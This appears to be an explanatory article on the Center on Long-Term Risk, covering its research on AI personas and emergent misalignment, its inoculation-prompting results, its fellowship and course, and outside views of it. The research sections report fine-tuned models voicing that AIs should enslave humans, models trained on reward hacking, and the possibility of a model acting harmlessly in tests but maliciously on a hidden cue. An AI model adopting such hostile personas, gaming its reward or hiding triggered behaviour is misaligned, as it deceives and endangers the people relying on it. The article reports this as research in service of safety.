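This matters for safety because developers can't always train against a bad behavior directly. To stop a model from ever "reward hacking", or exploiting flaws in how its work is graded, they would need tasks without such flaws. Shaping the model's general character might be easier. But Warncke and colleagues call their approach "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. Heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, might produce the same tendencies whatever persona the model starts with. A superintelligent AI's personas might also be too alien for human intuitions to help. One reader objected that training data contains far too many personas to study them all, so researchers first need to know which ones affect behavior.

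### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, on which CLR collaborated. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code alone therefore didn't cause the change, which probably came from what the code implied about the assistant's character.

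According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, its researchers later showed that training on examples of reward hacking can have the same effect. In a further case study, the effect also appeared when the training data expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences and contained no bad behavior.

These experiments show that a hostile persona can appear without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence about sadism, since a model can produce text saying that AIs should rule over humans without being disposed to make anyone suffer. CLR has studied spite more directly, by testing whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in general. As of its 2025 review, CLR had not published the results.

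### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a cheap way to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with training data in which every answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose the developer wants only the capitals:

1. Before each training example, the developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish."
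2. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples and leaves the answers as they were.
3. The developer removes the instruction and uses the model normally. It now answers in capitals, but in English.

This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so the model doesn't learn much of a general habit of speaking it, but does learn to write in capitals, which no instruction accounts for. To prevent emergent misalignment, the developer uses the same method with an instruction that asks for malicious behavior.

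*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports results for three 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards. Fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment rates of 6.6% to 7.3% without inoculation and 0.2% to 0.3% with a strong inoculation prompt.

Some of the benefit in such experiments may arise because the model ties everything it learns to a sentence that appears in every training example. This is less useful because wanted traits fade along with unwanted ones when the sentence is removed. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this "conditionalization" and looked for it in seven experimental setups from two earlier papers.

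In one setup, they trained a model on playful answers in French and tried to keep the French without the playfulness. A fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. Using thousands of wordings of the request restored most of the French and increased the playfulness only slightly.

The results were less encouraging for emergent misalignment. Varying the wording eliminated the protection after training on insecure code, and removed most of it after training on reward hacking. In the insecure code test, an irrelevant prompt also reduced misalignment significantly. So did a prompt that asked for insecure code, but a model given that instruction already writes the kind of code in the training data, so it may have learned very little.

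The pattern didn't hold for the Spanish and capitals data, where irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over more strongly to other contexts. Riché and Warncke used fairly weak models and only one training run per data point. They conclude that earlier results point in the right direction but that conditionalization explains part of the effect, though they can't determine how much.

The study of the 6.9-billion-parameter models included placebo prompts. Prompts that asked for the bad trait reduced misalignment more than the placebos did, so inoculation does seem to have an effect of its own. However, a model might still look harmless in tests but act maliciously when it meets a particular cue. Even a rare cue could matter for s-risks if the model is powerful enough.

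### How the announced topics changed

In its summer 2026 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said it had recently decided to narrow its persona work to malevolent personas. Its publications in the first half of the year had dealt with the broader problem of getting a model to generalize some personality traits and not others. CLR planned to publish an updated agenda soon.

The introductory program's focus shifted from conflict and malevolent actors to personas and SPIs, following a change in CLR's research, which was still mostly about AI conflict in 2022. In late 2024, Faville listed malevolent actors among the priority areas. In January 2026, CLR's *Announcing the CLR Fundamentals Program* listed them under "other relevant areas".

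CLR explains part of this change in its persona agenda. Its earlier experiments measured dangerous properties in models, mainly those that could make conflict worse. It now wants to understand how such properties arise and how to steer them, and it also considers AIs that would create suffering outside any conflict. CLR can run experiments on current models, although these can't show what future systems will be like. It has not given a similar explanation for moving malevolent people down the list, and the new order doesn't necessarily mean that it thinks they are less dangerous.

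### How CLR decides what might backfire

The macrostrategy work in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) is mainly about when interventions in AI development might backfire and how to evaluate their robustness.

Most of the published reasoning is in the beginner's guide. DiGiovanni argues that a useful intervention must change something that isn't inevitable, and that the change must last. Influencing the goals of the first AI able to lock in its own values could meet both conditions, because nobody would need to predict centuries of later events. Another option is to leave future people better prepared, since they will know more about the risks they face.

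DiGiovanni also compares targeted interventions, which block one specific path to an s-risk, with broad ones, such as promoting concern for more kinds of beings. Targeted work affects fewer things, so it has fewer ways to go wrong, but it depends on having the right model of the danger. Broad work can help in situations nobody foresaw but can also do unexpected harm. For example, people who care about animals or digital minds might create enormous numbers of them, and some of those lives might be miserable.

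By this standard, even AI alignment is risky. An aligned AI might serve a cruel owner, or it might spread sentient life through space without preventing the suffering that comes with it. Partial progress on alignment could also make near misses more likely.

CLR applies the same test to its own projects. In 2025 it worked on tools for judging whether its persona and SPI work would reduce s-risks or could make things worse. For 2026 it planned to identify the conditions under which that work would be safe to put into practice, and the real-world developments that would show the time was right. Jesse Clifton took a more pessimistic view, stepping down as director because he believed nobody can tell whether such efforts help or harm on balance.

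### The dispute over near misses

Most goals an AI could have have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI whose training fails completely will probably not aim to cause it. A near miss is more likely to lead to suffering, because the AI has learned that suffering matters and a small error can make it pursue suffering. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless precedent at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. An AI with a mistaken idea of happiness could also cause a disaster by creating as many "happy" minds as it can.

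Better alignment could therefore increase this risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that improved methods cut the chance of complete failure from 50% to 20% but raise the chance of a near miss from 0.1% to 0.2%. Extinction would be much less likely, but the chance of this kind of s-risk would double.

A commenter questioned the early 2024 course's focus on conflict and malevolent actors, citing a page that listed near misses and the unforeseen drives of unaligned AI as the two most likely s-risks from advanced AI, and malevolent actors as a lesser concern for now. The commenter also suggested that AI conflict might count as one of those unforeseen drives. If so, the course's priorities may match the page's on conflict and differ on near misses and malevolent actors.

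The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) replied that near misses are significantly less likely than comparable s-risks, and supported this only with a link to the beginner's guide. The guide explains how each kind of s-risk could happen, but gives no probabilities and doesn't compare near misses with the others. One argument for CLR's view is that a near miss requires training to get very close to success and then fail in one particular direction, whereas cruel rulers and destructive wars have many precedents. But CLR didn't include this argument in its reply, so a participant who disagrees has little to argue against.

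### Research that stays private

Much of the research behind the Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities is not public. In its 2022 review, CLR said it had not shared "a significant majority" of that year's work on conflict with its target audiences. Much of this was unfinished work on interventions and language models, which CLR planned to summarize directly for outside researchers and publish only in some cases. Other researchers had more ideas than they had written down. The 2025 work on robustness also remains mostly private, and CLR has used it mainly to guide its own two agendas.

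CLR is also careful about how it discusses s-risks, which suggests it thinks drawing more attention to them could do harm. It didn't explain the danger in the 2022 review, but its other work points to some possible reasons. Threats target what the other side cares about, so a detailed public account of the worst outcomes could help an extortionist. DiGiovanni also warns that promoting a strong focus on suffering could lead people to take drastic, counterproductive action based on a flawed picture of the world.

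These are reasonable grounds for caution, but the caution makes CLR's work hard to check. Outsiders can repeat the inoculation experiments and dispute the results, as CLR's own researchers did, but they can't test the judgment that near misses are unlikely, or that a particular intervention is safe to try, in the same way because most of the reasoning is unavailable. Donors and prospective researchers have to take much of it on trust.

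## From the course to research work, and the evidence that it helps

People who don't want to take CLR's unpublished reasoning on trust can try to work there. Most of its recent researchers started in the Summer Research Fellowship, which began a year before the introductory program. After the first fellowship, CLR wrote in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* that newly interested people needed to get up to speed with its thinking, and that one-to-one calls couldn't do this at scale. The intro seminars were its first attempt to fix this bottleneck.

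### What fellows do

The fellowship lasts about two months, usually between June and September at CLR's London office. Fellows in London usually get £4,925 a month. Each fellow works on a research project with a supervisor, who is normally from CLR but sometimes from outside. According to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship* page, the main purpose is to help fellows develop their careers, and research output is secondary. Some past fellows were more than a month into the fellowship before they started what became their main project.

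The fellowship's pay has depended on CLR's finances. During the funding shortfall, the *Summer Research Fellowship 2023* announcement (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) offered between £1,800 and £4,000 a month because CLR didn't yet know what it could afford.

CLR describes four common kinds of fellow:

- Students, some still in high school, who have a strong interest in s-risks and want to try research.
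- People seriously considering a switch to s-risk research.
- People who plan a research or related career elsewhere and first want to understand s-risk macrostrategy.
- Experienced researchers, such as PhD students, whose own projects overlap with CLR's. They don't have to put s-risks first.

Recent rounds have favored people considering the switch. Up to 2025, CLR also reassured applicants that many past fellows had little or no research experience. It left that line out of its 2026 announcement, *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026). For empirical work, it said there that it mainly wanted people who had done research before, preferably on language models. There are still no formal requirements.

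Eight fellows started in summer 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists six working on model personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on s-risk macrostrategy. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a 2022 fellow, mentored the fellow working on safe Pareto improvements. None of the eight was working on AI governance, one of the course's topics, although CLR says it often tailors positions to the applicant.

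### Whether to take the course first

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) recommends taking the optional introductory program before the fellowship, saying that participants get a better sense of what the work involves and are better able to "hit the ground running" if they get in. CLR already gave the same advice in its *Winter 2024 CLR Foundations Course* (2024) announcement. Its *Expression of interest* page, for people who might want a job at CLR, also strongly recommends the course.

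The course now ends before applications for the summer fellowship close. The early 2026 round ended about three weeks before the 22 March deadline. The current round ends in December, and applications for next summer open in March 2027, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Work with us* page. In 2022, applications closed on 27 February, while the intro fellowship was still running.

The course probably helps applicants more in some research areas than in others. In 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked candidates who passed the first stage to write a research proposal of up to two pages and a list of further ideas, which could take 12 hours. Mentors then considered whether they wanted to supervise each candidate. Applicants who had just spent six weeks discussing CLR's research had an obvious advantage at this stage.

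The 2026 process had four stages:

1. A form that took as little as five minutes.
2. Written answers to longer questions, which took one to three hours.
3. A research test of about eight hours, for which CLR paid £350.
4. A video interview, in which candidates for empirical work presented their test results.

A month of reading about s-risks should help with the written questions. It is unlikely to help much with an empirical research test, and CLR now encourages applications from people who know less about its work but want to do empirical AI safety research. The course is probably more useful to macrostrategy applicants, because CLR expected to take at most one fellow in that area and particularly wanted someone familiar with its work.

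### Career calls, grants and affiliations

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) offers career calls of 30 to 60 minutes, according to its *Career advice* page. The calls are for people who understand the main ideas of two introductory articles on s-risks and who either prioritize reducing suffering or are very interested in CLR's priorities for other reasons. CLR doesn't give general career advice. In 2022 it had more than 150 calls and meetings with potential contributors, and it thought five to ten of these people might turn out to be really valuable.

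CLR also makes grants. Its *CLR Fund* page lists 46 up to March 2026. Three fund managers decide on applications as they arrive. Many grants pay for someone's studies or for a few months of independent research. The amounts vary a lot. One researcher received $1,300 for work on emergent misalignment, while a University of Michigan project on bargaining received about $251,000.

The grants and the fellowship often involve the same people. Niels Warncke received £3,200 in 2024 for a joint project with CLR staff before becoming a fellow. Julia Karbing was a fellow in 2021 and received about £10,000 in 2024 toward a doctorate. DiGiovanni, who now leads the SPI agenda, received about $83,000 for graduate study in 2020 and 2021, partly because DiGiovanni's fellowship application had impressed the fund managers.

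The newest route is the Research Affiliates Program, which CLR launched in June 2026 for people who can work without close supervision. Affiliates choose their own s-risk research and receive a salary on a one-year contract, which is renewable depending on the quality of their output. They meet a research manager weekly by default and report on their progress quarterly.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026) page listed four Affiliates as of November. One is James Faville, a 2022 fellow who later did community building at CLR and announced the Foundations Course. Another, Matthew Hampton, had received a $5,000 grant from the CLR Fund in February. CLR recommends that newcomers take the introductory program before expressing interest in becoming Affiliates. It expects those who skip it to have comparable background knowledge.

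### What participants thought of the course

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) surveyed participants in the first two years and published the averages. In 2021, it asked how likely they were to recommend the intro seminar to a "value-aligned friend or colleague". The average was 4.7 out of 5 for one seminar and 4.8 for the other.

The 2022 survey, which covered two groups of seven, had four questions:

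| Question about the intro fellowship | Average out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 8.0 |
| How far it met expectations | 8.4 |
| How it compared with an ideal intro fellowship | 7.7 |
| Whether they would recommend it to a friend with a similar background | 8.6 |

These are good scores, and they suggest that people who had chosen to spend time on s-risks didn't feel they had wasted it, but they can't show much more. In a group of 14, one participant answering 2 instead of 9 would lower the average by half a point, and the Center on Long-Term Risk didn't say how many of the 14 responded. People who already share the center's concerns are also likely to rate the program favorably.

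The ratings are old as well, and today's program is shorter and puts different topics first. CLR's reviews of 2023 and 2025 give no scores for the course, and no independent account by a participant seems to be public.

A more useful figure would be the number of course participants who went on to the fellowship, a grant or a job, but CLR hasn't published it. It wouldn't prove that the course led to those outcomes, since the keenest people probably take the course and would have applied without it, but it would show whether people follow the route CLR recommends.

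### What fellows thought of the fellowship

Fellows gave even higher ratings. In 2021, every fellow who answered the survey gave 5 out of 5 when asked whether they were glad to have taken part, and they averaged 9.9 out of 10 on whether they would recommend it to a friend. The nine fellows of 2022 averaged 4.8 out of 5 and 9.5 out of 10 on the same questions.

A comment under the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 hiring announcement gives reasons for caution about the survey results. Only 10 of the 14 fellows answered the 2021 survey. It wasn't anonymous, although people could leave out their names, and several respondents were working for CLR, on trial there or living on one of its grants. People in that position are unlikely to tell CLR that they regretted coming. The 2020 survey was anonymous, but several of its seven respondents had similar ties.

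CLR has sometimes asked people to estimate what they would otherwise have gained. Attendees at its October 2022 retreat rated the event, on average, 8.1 times as valuable as what they would have done instead. Such comparisons come closer to measuring the benefit of attending, but people are poor at judging what they would have gained by spending the time differently, especially just after an event they enjoyed.

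The individual accounts are also positive, but most are quotes CLR chose for its website. The more informative ones give specifics. Daniel Tan credits the fellowship with the work that became inoculation prompting and with a long-term collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute. Warncke had never seriously engaged with s-risks before taking part. Michael Aird, a 2020 fellow who later managed researchers at the research organization Rethink Priorities, drew on CLR's approach when he helped design another fellowship.

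### Where fellows went

The best evidence for the fellowship is that CLR hires from it. CLR says that most of the researchers it hired over the last four years had been fellows. Tristan Cook, now managing director, was a fellow in 2021, and Mia Taylor, research director until August 2025, was a fellow in 2022. Warncke now leads the empirical research.

CLR said its first fellowship, with nine fellows, led directly to at least four hires and two grants. None of those fellows could have taken the introductory program, because it didn't exist yet. In 2021, CLR offered permanent jobs to two of its 14 fellows, work trials to two and grants to two. Three of the 14 ended up on the permanent staff.

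The high share of former fellows among new staff is partly due to how CLR hires. In 2021, 64 people applied for a permanent research job. CLR made one offer and was still considering two more, and all three candidates had also applied for the fellowship. CLR did not decide on any of them until they had finished the fellowship. The fellowship therefore works as a long job trial, and one would expect many new staff to be former fellows even if they learned nothing over the summer.

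Other fellows found work elsewhere. Lewis Hammond joined the Cooperative AI Foundation part-time while finishing a doctorate, and Hjalmar Wijk went to the Alignment Research Center. In its 2022 fundraising appeal, CLR called the fellowship a springboard to several such organizations, but added in a footnote that it had "not systematically assessed to what extent CLR made a significant difference" to these careers. It had said much the same about its career calls the previous year.

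That admission matters because the fellows were strong candidates before they arrived. Some were already working on doctorates and might have reached similar jobs without CLR. CLR could check this by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. It has had enough applicants to do so, but with around ten fellows a year the results would be noisy.

Counting hires also doesn't show whether they stay at CLR or do useful work after leaving. CLR's annual review mentions only one hire from the 2025 fellowship, Tan. Since May 2026, Tan has been on sabbatical with the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, and the move may become permanent. If it does, CLR will have lost a researcher within about a year, but the fellowship may still have been worthwhile if Tan continues to do useful safety work.

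### How hard it is to get in

| Year | Applications | Offers | Offers as a share of applications | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 67 | 11 | 16% | 9 |
| 2021 | 79 | 13 | 16% | 14 |
| 2022 | 81 | 10 | 12% | 9 |
| 2023 | 174 | 13 | 7% | 10 |
| 2024 | 219 | 10 | 5% | Unclear |
| 2025 | A record | Unclear | Unclear | 4 |
| 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 8 |

Two people who accepted offers in 2020 postponed to 2021, which helps explain why 2021 had more fellows than offers. The gap for 2024 remains because the Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't seem to have published an annual review for 2024, and its plans for 2025 contain no results from summer 2024.

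The 2025 fellowship was the sixth, since CLR's list has one every year from 2020, but it appears as the fifth in both those plans and the 2025 review. Clifton correctly called the 2023 round the fourth.

If "record" means more than the 219 applications of 2024, fewer than 2% of applicants became fellows in 2025. But CLR's initial application form took two to three hours in 2024 and as little as five minutes in 2025, so the record probably includes many people who would not have filled out the longer one. CLR's earlier acceptance rates weren't unusual for the field. The Existential Risk Alliance, which ran a similar summer fellowship, took 31 of 631 applicants in 2023, or about 5%.

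The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says it intentionally kept the 2025 cohort small to protect the quality of mentoring and its hiring bar. This is believable, because CLR set the limit before it saw the applications. In its announcement, *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* (2025), CLR predicted that it would make two to four offers, and possibly none, because few people were available to mentor. Fellows new to research need a lot of attention, and four well-supervised fellows may well achieve more than ten poorly supervised ones. Still, the shortage of mentors constrained CLR's choice. With more mentors, it could presumably have taken more people at the same standard, and in 2026 it took twice as many.

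A reader of Clifton's review asked whether a lack of talent was the main bottleneck, given how many good candidates there were for entry-level places. CLR replied that talent and funding were both important constraints. It added that donating around $100,000 a year could do a great deal of good, but that people well suited to working directly on s-risks still had a strong case for doing so. CLR also currently offers £5,000 to people who refer a successful candidate for a permanent job, so it evidently still finds some kinds of researcher hard to recruit.

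Most people who take the course are therefore unlikely to get a fellowship. That matters less for participants who already work in AI governance or alignment and want to reduce s-risks through that work. A short reading course may help them most, but CLR has published nothing about what they did afterwards.

### What outsiders think of CLR

CLR printed four testimonials in its 2022 fundraising appeal, including Aird's. Lukas Finnveden, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought CLR worked on the most important areas for reducing future suffering and was good at producing new knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo praised the summer fellows program and its alumni, but he was not a neutral judge. He had recently left CLR for OpenAI and still mentored CLR's fellows.

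Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from superintelligent AI, was glad that somebody was doing CLR's job and said CLR had seemed to "occasionally make small amounts of legible-to-me progress". Soares would have endorsed CLR more strongly if it had spent less effort on what looked like "obvious dead-ends", but thought any progress in this area was laudable and that nobody else was even trying.

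CLR deserves credit for publishing Soares's comments in a fundraising appeal. Soares didn't say which projects were the dead ends, and CLR has since changed much of its research, so the criticism may no longer apply. The praise is mostly for attempting the work at all, which is a weaker recommendation than saying CLR does it well.
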